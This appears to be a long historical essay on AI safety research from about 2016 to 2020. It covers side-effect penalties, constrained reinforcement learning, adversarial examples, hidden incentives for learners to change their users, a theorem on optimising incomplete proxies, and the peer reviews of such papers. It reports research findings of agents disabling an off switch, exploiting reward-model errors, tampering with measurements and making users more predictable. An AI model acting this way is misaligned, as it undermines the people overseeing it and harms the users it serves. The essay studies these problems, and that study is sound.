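Leike and colleagues acknowledged that this could seem unfair, because the agents had done what the reward function asked. They replied that real designers will also leave things out, and that they wanted agents to follow an objective in spirit. They also warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

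### How to measure a side effect

Four of the gridworld researchers then worked on a general penalty for side effects, which *Concrete Problems* had suggested. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent this reward at each step:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β*d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state that the agent's action leads to and *s*′ₜ₊₁ is a baseline state to compare it with. The function *d* measures how far the agent has departed from the baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

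Amodei and colleagues had already warned that using the starting state as the baseline could make an agent interfere with changes it did not cause. In one of the test games, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it.

Their alternative, a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, creates a different problem. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step alone, then projecting the two outcomes forward to catch delayed effects.

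They also had to choose the measure *d*. One option is to check whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but this treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad. Relative reachability measures how much the agent has reduced its access to every possible state *x*:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

|*S*| is the number of states. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't.

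Suppose the box game has 20 states, and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline. If pushing the box sideways makes 2 of them unreachable, the penalty is 2/20 = 0.1. If pushing it into the corner makes 12 unreachable, the penalty is 0.6. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases, because the agent can't restore the exact starting position even after the sideways push. It can push the box back, but the agent then ends up on the other side of the box. In the experiments, agents with the simpler penalty pushed the box into the corner, while agents with relative reachability took the safe route.

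In one experiment closer to the long-term concern, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the game before the agent reached its goal. Using the "never acted" baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent disabled the switch when they penalised only losses of reachability, but not when they penalised gains as well. They warned that this stricter penalty could discourage an agent from making useful changes.

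The introduction motivates the work with examples involving vases and an antivirus agent that deletes too many files. It doesn't mention very powerful agents, and the paper doesn't cite Bostrom. But largely the same people had written about such agents a few months earlier in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, so the everyday examples are poor evidence of what worried them.

The exact method worked only on tiny boards, because it required a perfect simulator and computing how reachable each state was from every other state. Measuring side effects against a baseline of doing nothing also remained a problem. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so the penalty would ignore coffee that it spilled in the car.

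### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

A penalty for every large change also discourages changes that people want. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* gives the example of a robot that buys coffee instead of making it, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee maker. The article explains the idea behind an ICLR paper by Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), which proposed that a robot could infer some missing preferences from its surroundings.

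People have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, someone has probably taken care to walk around it. The robot considers many possible reward functions for the room's occupant, Alice, and calculates how likely each one makes the state it finds:

*p*(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ *p*(τ | θ)

Here *s*₀ is the state when the robot arrives, θ describes a possible reward function, and the sum covers every history τ that could have ended in *s*₀. The robot chooses the θ that makes *s*₀ most probable, taking into account any prior beliefs about θ. It then combines this inferred reward with the reward for its own task.

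Suppose Alice had a 60% chance of breaking the vase if she didn't care about it and a 10% chance if she did. The chance of finding it intact is then 40% in the first case and 90% in the second, so finding it intact multiplies the odds that she cares by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. The robot learns much less about carpets, because they look the same whether or not she has walked on them.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on small grids. The robot avoided a vase and a moving toy train. After seeing apples in a basket near some trees, it picked more apples without being told to. It also put a battery in the train to keep it running, whereas an agent using relative reachability treated the loss of the battery as a side effect to avoid. When the vase stood where Alice would never have walked, relative reachability protected it but the new method did not, because the vase's survival was no evidence that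 she cared about it.

The paper's main example is a household robot. Shah and colleagues mention more advanced systems at the end of the main text. They note that people want oxygen in the atmosphere even though they didn't put it there, a preference the method would miss. They write that this hardly matters for household robots but "may become important for more capable AI systems". The ICLR paper also cites a source from outside the conference literature, a post by Alex Turner on an online forum for alignment research.

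Shah was more explicit about long-term safety in discussion with readers of that forum. Shah explained that nobody should give a superintelligent system the inferred preferences as its goal, because the system would find ways to exploit flaws in them. The method was meant to prevent some bad outcomes and learn more about people's preferences without asking more of them, a weaker aim than preventing catastrophe. When a reader asked what would prevent catastrophe in an AI system that used the method, Shah suggested that the method might be part of a system that follows human norms, but admitted to having no account of how the idea would lead to a solution to AI safety.

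The method assumes that the robot already knows how its world works, for instance that vases break but don't mend themselves. The ICLR paper calls this assumption unrealistic, but on the forum Shah was not too worried about it, because a powerful AI system should understand such facts well. The assumption is a serious weakness for the robots of 2019, but less so for much more capable systems. Shah presented the forum comments as personal views that the co-authors might not share.

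*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later reduced the dependence on hand-written knowledge. Its algorithm used learned models to simulate backwards what a person must have done, and could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

Turner's idea became a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, defined the agent's reward as:

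*R*ᴬᵁᴾ(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*R* is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The designer supplies *n* auxiliary reward functions, which need not describe anything that people want. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect from auxiliary function *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*.

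Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, worth 10 and 6 to the agent if it does nothing. Smashing through a vase earns 3 points on the task but reduces the first value from 10 to 4. Walking around the vase earns 2 points and reduces the first value only to 9. The second value stays at 6 either way. The average change is (6 + 0)/2 = 3 for smashing the vase and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for walking around it.

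With λ = 0.5, smashing the vase is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and going around it is worth 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, so the agent goes around. With λ = 0.1, the values are 2.7 and 1.95, so the agent smashes the vase. Because the formula uses the absolute size of each change, it also penalises an agent for becoming better at pursuing other goals. This connects the formula to the theorems on power-seeking that Turner was working on separately.

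Earlier versions of AUP had worked on small gridworlds with dozens of states. Turner and colleagues applied it to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Its reward does not depend on the fragile patterns of green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed these patterns.

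They used only one auxiliary reward function and did not design it by hand. The agent first moved around at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| SafeLife task | Reward, compared with PPO | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
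|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy levels | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells to avoid | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 11% higher | 39% |

A simple penalty on every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward, and on the fourth it usually earned nothing. AUP helped less in a separate comparison on easy levels, where its side effects were just over half of PPO's instead of 28%. The researchers were surprised that four or eight auxiliary functions worked worse than one. When they made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

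The introduction covers near-term and long-term harms in one sentence, with examples ranging from a robot that breaks equipment, to recommendation systems that radicalise their users, to "potential future AI systems which negatively transform the world". It cites Bostrom and Russell for the last example. The broader impact statement warns that reinforcement learning could produce policies with "catastrophic impact", and that developers might cut corners on safety to get ahead of competitors.

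### The reviews of the SafeLife paper

The NeurIPS page for *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) has five reviews. One reviewer called side effects "a topic relevant to the NeurIPS community", another described the work as "significant progress on an important problem in AI safety", and a third placed it in "the important area of AI controllability". None of the reviewers of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had discussed risk from AI in 2016. Five reviews of one paper can't establish a general change, but these reviewers accepted unwanted behaviour as a research topic without needing to be persuaded.

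The reviewers mainly praised the move to a harder environment. One called the paper "ground-breaking" because it was the first to show strong results outside toy tasks, and raised the score from 7 to 8 after the rebuttal. Two others doubted its novelty because both the method and the test environment already existed. Another reviewer asked what a given reduction in the side-effect score would mean in more realistic settings.

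None of the reviewers commented on future AI systems that transform the world. If the sentence about them was already in the submission, it did not visibly help or hurt the paper.

Most of the reviewers found the theoretical results unclear or unhelpful. The NeurIPS meta-review recommended accepting the paper for its experiments and relayed a suggestion to drop the theory section to make more room for experimental details and related work. The final version puts the theory in an appendix.

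One reviewer complained that the paper did not cite research on constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent must keep a measured quantity below a limit, and asked for a comparison with it. The final version cites this research but does not include the comparison. A fair test would have been difficult to design because a constrained agent needs to be told what counts as damage. Giving it the number of green cells disturbed would have provided information that AUP was meant to do without. Turner and colleagues similarly write that listing every constraint is as difficult as specifying a complete reward function.

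### Safe exploration as a limit on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning offered a precise definition of safe behaviour. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), an ICML paper, Joshua Achiam and colleagues developed an algorithm, CPO, for training neural networks under such limits. If *J*(π) is the total reward that a policy π can expect and *J*ᶜ(π) its expected total cost, the problem is to:

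maximise *J*(π) subject to *J*ᶜ(π) ≤ *d*

The designer chooses what counts as a cost, such as a collision, and sets the limit *d*.

Suppose one policy earns 100 points with 30 collisions and another earns 80 with 20. If the limit is 25 collisions, the agent must choose the second. A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each collision, but would then have to guess the right size. At 1 point per collision, the first policy scores higher, 70 to 60. At 3 points, the second scores higher, 20 to 10. A constraint lets the designer state the acceptable level directly, but a policy with 20 collisions then counts as safe.

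CPO improves the policy in small steps. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) explains that identifying which policies respect the limit would require precise predictions about policies the agent has not yet tried. CPO therefore approximates reward and cost with linear functions around the current policy, and looks for the best nearby policy whose predicted cost is acceptable. It uses the KL divergence to define "nearby", as Ziegler and colleagues later did for language models. Because its predictions of reward and cost are approximate, CPO guarantees only that the agent will nearly satisfy the constraint during training.

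Achiam and colleagues described their work as a step towards using reinforcement learning in the real world, where limits on behaviour are "sometimes necessary for the sake of safety". Their algorithm can enforce a limit on any cost the designer can measure.

In 2019 OpenAI researchers Ray and Achiam joined Dario Amodei in turning the approach into a benchmark. Their paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, opened with the example of robots that should never injure people while learning. They expected more training to happen in the real world because some things, including interactions between people and AI, are hard to simulate. They proposed making constrained reinforcement learning "the main formalism for safe exploration".

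OpenAI's benchmark Safety Gym has 18 main environments, according to the technology news site Packt Hub. In a typical task, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. The release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. This is close to what *Concrete Problems* meant by safe exploration.

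*AI Safety Gridworlds* had also used a constraint for safe exploration. One of its games gives a robot a reading of its distance from the water and requires it to stay dry even while learning. Neither A2C nor Rainbow used the reading, so both stepped into the water more than 100 times before learning to reach the goal. Leike and colleagues cited CPO as one possible solution. But safe exploration was one of the paper's eight problems, and in several of the others the agent receives no signal that anything is wrong.

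Later work adopted the narrower definition. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) said that unsafe behaviour is among the things "best captured through constraints", and proposed a simpler algorithm for enforcing them. *GUARD* (2023) introduced a larger benchmark based partly on Safety Gym. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) listed AI Safety Gridworlds and Safety Gym next to each other as environments for testing safe reinforcement learning algorithms.

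A cost limit works well when designers know what to avoid and can measure it reliably, as they often can with collisions. Krakovna and colleagues considered it too inflexible as a general defence against side effects. It also gives little protection against an agent that can tamper with the measurement, as in the tomato game. These cases matter most for long-term risk, and a good score on Safety Gym is weak evidence that an agent would be safe in them.

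### Why researchers studied adversarial examples

Much of the research on robustness concerned adversarial examples, inputs that someone has designed to make a model fail. In the best-known cases, a change to an image that people can barely see makes a classifier give it the wrong label. An attacker who starts with image *x* and correct label *y* looks for the change δ that does the most harm:

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

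*L* measures the classifier's error, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change allowed.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total adds 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10 to it, which may be enough to change the label.

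The researchers who first reported such errors in deep networks did not present them as a security problem, but many later papers did. For instance, an ICLR 2018 paper by Cihang Xie and colleagues claimed that adversarial examples "pose a great security danger to the deployment of commercial machine learning systems". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues quoted this claim in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) and examined whether the attacks in such papers were realistic. They found well over fifty papers that used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly.

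A common example was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Designers of self-driving cars need other safeguards anyway, because signs can blow down. Malware authors were another popular example, but they can rewrite a program as much as they like as long as it still works. Someone trying to get past both a face recognition system and a human guard would do better with a good disguise than with glasses that fool only the computer.

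Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case in which the attacker needed a change that nobody could notice. They also observed that an attacker might not need to change anything, because ordinary classifiers already make mistakes. Many of the defences they reviewed raised the classifier's normal error rate. If a defence raises it from 2% to 10%, someone who submits unaltered images will get a mistake after about 10 attempts on average instead of 50.

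They also tested the leading defence for images of handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks under the standard rules. When they let the attacker change background pixels freely while leaving the digit readable, the defence failed every time. In another test, they drew lines across the images at random angles, and it took a median of six attempts to fool the model.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought that the normal error rate was a poor guide to security because attackers look for mistakes that are easy to find and repeat. He had earlier helped to introduce the small-change rules as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to do so.

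Gilmer and colleagues advised researchers either to study realistic attackers or to present their work as a contribution to machine learning rather than security. They also described adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, which suggests a reason to study them even without a human attacker. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, for instance, the agents exploited errors in a reward model.

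Leike and colleagues gave robustness a lower priority than specification. An agent usually earns more reward by becoming more robust, so it has an incentive to improve, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. This argument is less convincing when the fragile component is the reward model itself, because the agent then gains from the model's errors.

The near-term motives in these robustness papers may have been no more realistic than a long-term one. Reviewers at ICLR accepted the paper by Xie and colleagues with its broad claim about commercial systems. Reviewers could also assess a defence against small changes without asking whether any criminal would attack that way. A familiar harm such as a car crash may have seemed to need less justification than a distant one.

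## 2019–2020: Near-term examples, impact statements and disagreement among reviewers

By 2019, researchers who worried about long-term risk could write about familiar harms from recommendation systems, as well as car crashes and clumsy robots. These systems already chose which videos, articles and posts people saw online, and critics blamed them for spreading misinformation and extreme views. Two papers from 2019 and 2020 used them as their main example. In the public reviews of one, a reviewer objected that the paper assumed general-purpose AI, then raised their score after the authors promised a more familiar setting.

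### The Safe Machine Learning workshop

ICLR held workshops on particular topics for the first time in 2019. Viktoriya Krakovna, who had worked on the DeepMind gridworlds, co-organised one called Safe Machine Learning. One of its main goals, wrote Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, was to bring together "near and long term safety research communities". The organisers sorted both kinds of research into three areas:

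- specification, or defining the purpose of a system, which covered reward hacking, side effects, preference learning and fairness
- robustness, or designing a system to withstand disturbances, which covered adaptation, verification, worst-case robustness and safe exploration
- assurance, or monitoring and controlling a system, which covered interpretability, monitoring, privacy and interruptibility

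These headings do not separate long-term risk from other work. Fairness appears beside reward hacking, and privacy appears beside interruptibility, which Orseau and Armstrong had linked to fears about superintelligence. A researcher could present a paper in any of the three areas without taking a position on how capable AI would become.

The programme was less balanced than the headings suggested. Krakovna counted five of the 35 accepted papers as long-term safety or value alignment and the other 30 as near-term safety. Fourteen of those 30 were about adversarial examples, as were half of the near-term submissions. About 100 people attended.

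Most of the five long-term papers studied small, present-day problems. Ryan Carey modified three standard test environments, including a video pinball game, so that the reward an agent observed differed from the true one. Carey tested a "quantilizing" agent, which picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the one that looks best. This agent earned more true reward than either an ordinary reinforcement learning agent or one that imitated demonstrations. Kenton and colleagues studied how to avoid catastrophes, but only in gridworlds. Vanessa Kosoy proposed an algorithm that hands some decisions to an adviser to avoid traps. Only Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield dealt with policy, proposing that AI developers buy regulatory services from private firms that the government oversees.

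The workshop's panels discussed how far the two communities' problems overlapped. One suggestion was that an agent which games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for the reward function, so work on robustness could contribute to value alignment. But there was a warning that similar problems might need different solutions, since a method that works for a near-term problem may not be general enough for value alignment. That warning applies to any paper that justifies long-term research with a near-term example.

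### A learner that changes its users

The remaining long-term paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* (2019), was about systems that make their task easier by changing the people they deal with. David Krueger gave a talk on it on 6 May. Krakovna explained the idea with a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot could make this easier to predict by waking the owner early in the morning.

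The abstract of the workshop paper, by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, uses a different example: content recommendation, where the choice of what to show can change users' preferences or drive them away. The papers Krakovna counted as long-term therefore include one whose abstract mentions only systems already in use.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) developed the idea further in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, which uses the term for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Suppose a company judges a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, for example by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to guess. Such changes are not always harmful. A good collision alarm also changes its own data, because drivers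 who hear it avoid the crash it predicted.

The incentive to change users may exist without affecting what a system learns. If a system is trained only on its score for the present prediction, it is not rewarded for influencing which users return tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues called such an incentive "hidden". They worried that engineers might not know it was there and could expose it through an apparently harmless change to the training method.

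They designed two simple tests for this. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0, and its penalty is the squared error. If its predictions had no effect on the numbers, the best prediction would be 0 for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. If each number normally has a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts 0 for both has an average error of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has an average error of about 1.25 on the second and none on the first, so it reduces its total error by predicting the second number less accurately in order to change the first.

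The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

On any step, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating, but an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent should maximize only its immediate reward and defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the agent is giving up present reward to improve its future situation, which setting γ to 0 was meant to prevent.

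Ordinary training methods passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the reward had not changed. Each learner still optimised only its immediate reward, but the selection process favoured those whose earlier actions had led to a good score.

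Q-learning sometimes failed even without this selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly gets two of the payoffs in the table, −0.5 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating, so cooperation can look as good as defection. Orseau and Armstrong had proved that Q-learning would not learn to avoid interruptions, but here it sometimes acted on an incentive that a discount factor of 0 should have removed. In both cases, the agent's behaviour depended on the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

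Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner improves its future situation, another learner gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although cooperation could still reach 20% with ten learners and selection after every step.

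The remedy did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and people who see articles that don't interest them use the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the simulation usually contained only one type of user. Because these effects were built in, the result is evidence that a training method can speed up such changes, but not that real news services were causing them.

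The 2020 preprint opens with content recommendation and connects it to fake news and filter bubbles. It leaves discussion of more advanced AI to the related work section, where Krueger and colleagues write that incentives to influence the world are "at the heart of many concerns about the safety of advanced AI systems", citing Omohundro and Bostrom. But one point in the introduction also applies to much more capable systems. Any system trained on people's feedback could improve its score by changing what people want, so that their wishes are easier to satisfy.

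Krueger had worried about superhuman AI for years, so the paper's restrained opening does not reflect a lack of concern about the long term. It is also not clearly a concession to reviewers, since the workshop abstract had already used the recommendation example. That example suits the problem well because recommendation systems learn continuously from people they also influence, and it needs less explaining than a robot that wakes its owner to win a prediction game.

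### Impact statements at NeurIPS 2020

The broader impact statement that NeurIPS required in 2020 gave every author a place to discuss harm, including authors whose introductions were entirely technical. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted the content of such statements into themes. Some themes concern whether researchers expected good or bad effects, and how specific and certain they were. Others concern the area affected, such as bias, the environment, labour or privacy, or recommendations for reducing future harm.

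All four of those areas can involve systems already in use. But Nanayakkara and colleagues give them as examples, so they do not show how often authors wrote about long-term or catastrophic risk.

Authors interested in long-term safety used the statement in different ways. The summarisation paper and Turner and colleagues' SafeLife paper both warn of severe harm in theirs. The statement in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, another NeurIPS paper from 2020, begins with the growing capability of AI systems and then gives the present-day example of recommendation algorithms that optimise for clicks and so spread clickbait and misinformation. Three papers by safety researchers are a poor sample of the conference, but they show that even authors who thought about distant harms did not reserve the new section for them.

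### When an objective leaves something out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, presented a paper at NeurIPS 2020 on when it becomes harmful to optimise an objective that covers only some of what people want. They posted a preprint the following February.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world. The person's utility *U* increases with each attribute. A constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 determines which states *s* are possible, so the person cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. A robot receives a proxy for *U* that covers only *J* < *L* of the attributes, and it changes the world to raise the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

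The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum. The model represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the attributes' squares at 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely difficult to measure.

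Suppose that the system starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below 0. The table shows one possible course of training.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

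Utility rises at first and reaches its maximum midway. But the proxy can still increase, so the system keeps shifting attention away from diversity and well-being until utility is lower than at the start. Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern in their summaries.

The loss in this example has a limit, because squaring an attribute means that negative well-being would use up attention instead of freeing it. The paper's main theorem is about worlds where giving up some of one attribute always makes room for more of another. A simpler case with two attributes shows how bad the outcome can then be. Let utility be −e^(−*x*) − e^(−*y*), let *x* + *y* = 0, and reward the robot only for *x*:

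| State (*x*, *y*) | Proxy, −e^(−*x*) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | −2 |
| (1, −1) | −0.37 | −3.1 |
| (3, −3) | −0.05 | −20 |
| (5, −5) | −0.01 | −148 |

Between the last two rows, the proxy improves by only 0.04, while the person loses about 128. The robot continues because the proxy does not include *y*. It stops only when *y* reaches its lowest possible value, so the final harm depends on how far *y* can fall.

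The theorem gives the general condition for this. Choose any level of utility *u*, however low, and consider the set of states that are both possible and at least that good:

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

If this set is compact for every *u*, then optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to *u* or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that if this guarantee holds for every such proxy, the set must be compact for every *u*.

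The proof of the main direction starts from a state with the highest proxy score among those with utility of at least *u*. Compactness ensures that such a state exists. From there, the robot can slightly reduce an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least *u*, so its own utility must be below *u*. A robot that raises the proxy as far as possible will end up in states with utility below *u*, whatever algorithm it uses.

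The harm depends on this condition. If utility were *x* + *y* and the constraint were still *x* + *y* = 0, moving from (0, 0) to (5, −5) would leave utility at 0. In the exponential case, the harm comes from diminishing returns. Each extra unit of *x* adds less utility than the last, while each further loss of *y* lowers utility more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with the "sensitivity" of an attribute, the utility gained from raising it per unit of the constraint used up. At (5, −5) the sensitivity of *x* is e^(−5), or about 0.007, and that of *y* is e^5, or about 148.

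### Two ways to limit the harm

One remedy in the paper is to make the robot keep every attribute the proxy omits unchanged. A rise in the proxy then means a rise in utility, because nothing else has changed. This is an idealised version of the side-effect penalties that Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues had studied. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it would be hard to implement for a large and unknown set of attributes.

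The other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This is not enough if the robot may behave in the worst way the proxy permits. It could then destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" robot, one that reduces an omitted attribute only to benefit a rewarded one.

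With an efficient robot, the person should reward whichever attributes have the highest sensitivity at the time. In the two-attribute case, suppose the world is at (2, −2), where utility is about −7.5. There, *y* has a sensitivity of 7.4 and *x* has a sensitivity of 0.14, so the person rewards *y*. Utility rises to −2 as the robot moves towards (0, 0). The person then has to stop the robot, because utility would fall back to −7.5 by (−2, 2). The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

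In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but it requires the assumptions of both. The interactive method also requires a robot that does not stop people from changing its objective, and the paper cites *The Off-Switch Game* on this point.

### The reviewers disagree about the premise

NeurIPS's page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) has four reviews. The reviewer most hostile to the paper's premise wrote, "I fundamentally disagree with the setup of the problem." This reviewer thought the model assumed an AI agent that could perform arbitrary tasks. They wrote that no system could do so at the time and perhaps none ever would, for technical or ethical reasons. They argued that engineers built systems for specific tasks and already tested whether their objectives led to acceptable behaviour. The reviewer also doubted that a list of numbers with a single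 total could represent human preferences, and concluded that the work had low significance.

The same reviewer called the paper "extremely well written and enjoyable to read" and found its result on optimisation interesting, but had a low opinion of its significance because of its premise. Reviewers of earlier papers on value alignment and learning from preferences had asked for realistic examples or ignored the long-term motive, but none had openly rejected the idea of general-purpose AI.

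The objection is only partly right about the model. The theorem requires a system that can affect things its objective omits, as a recommendation system does when it makes content less diverse, but the system need not be able to do every task. However, the theorem also assumes that the robot optimises its proxy as far as possible. A weak system might never get past the middle row of the recommendation table, where it is still doing good, so the result matters more for powerful optimisers.

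Another reviewer took the opposite view of long-term work, and liked both the paper's goals and its attempt to make ideas from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) precise. But this reviewer initially placed the paper moderately below acceptance because the mathematics was hard to follow. In plain words, the reviewer wrote, the main theorem amounted to little more than saying that utility can fall without limit unless the robot can move arbitrarily far without that happening. The reviewer recommended using linear utility, a convex set of possible states and more pictures, so that readers would not think the results were deeper than they were.

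A third reviewer quoted Russell's 2014 remark on Edge.org about neglected variables going to extreme values, and was pleased that someone had formalised it.

This reviewer doubted the remedies. If the objective omits a growing tree, a robot that must keep everything constant will have to keep cutting the tree. Krakovna and colleagues had described the same problem with the robot that takes sushi off a conveyor belt. The interactive remedy seemed to require knowing which attributes people care about most, and anyone who knew that much about the true utility function could give the robot that function.

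The remaining reviewer thought misalignment was an important problem and that the authors had motivated it well. But the reviewer complained that the model had no clear connection to existing models of people or to reinforcement learning, and that it seemed obvious that leaving out attributes could cause large losses.

### The rebuttal and the revised scores

In the rebuttal, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell promised to connect the paper to current applications. They pointed out that their impact statement already discussed recommendation systems, and offered to make them a running example, with users' attention as the limited resource. They also offered to present the results with linear utility and move the general versions to an appendix.

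The reviewer who had rejected the premise replied that the change could make the work "feel more grounded in a near-term problem" and raised the score for that reason, but did not withdraw the objection to general-purpose AI. The authors had proposed a new example and a simpler presentation without changing their question about incomplete objectives.

The reviewer who had asked for simpler mathematics raised the score to 7 because the authors planned to simplify it. This reviewer welcomed the new examples but wrote that they should not be a condition of acceptance: "long-term safety work should be publishable in Neurips too." The reviewer who had raised the problem of the growing tree thought the rebuttal had not really addressed it and left the evaluation unchanged.

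The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) lists three separate concerns: whether the results applied to current systems, whether the conditions were clear, and a "more philosophical" concern, presumably the objection to the premise. The rebuttal had dealt with the lack of clarity, and the technical contribution outweighed the other two concerns, according to the meta-reviewer, who also wanted more theory papers that formalised "accepted lore". The promised example improved one reviewer's score, but the meta-reviewer did not give it as a reason for acceptance.

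### What the published introduction contains

The published version uses the same example as the rebuttal. After retelling the story of King Midas, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that misalignment has already caused significant harm, and that content recommendation is "perhaps the clearest demonstration". They link engagement metrics to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation. They return to the example in its own section before the theorems, and again when they discuss efficient robots.

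The submission would be the best evidence of what changed. The preprint cannot show this, because it dates from February 2021, after the conference, and has the same introduction as the proceedings version. In the rebuttal, the authors mentioned recommendation systems only as part of the impact statement and said they would add the running example. The example section was therefore almost certainly added after submission, and the paragraph in the introduction probably was too.

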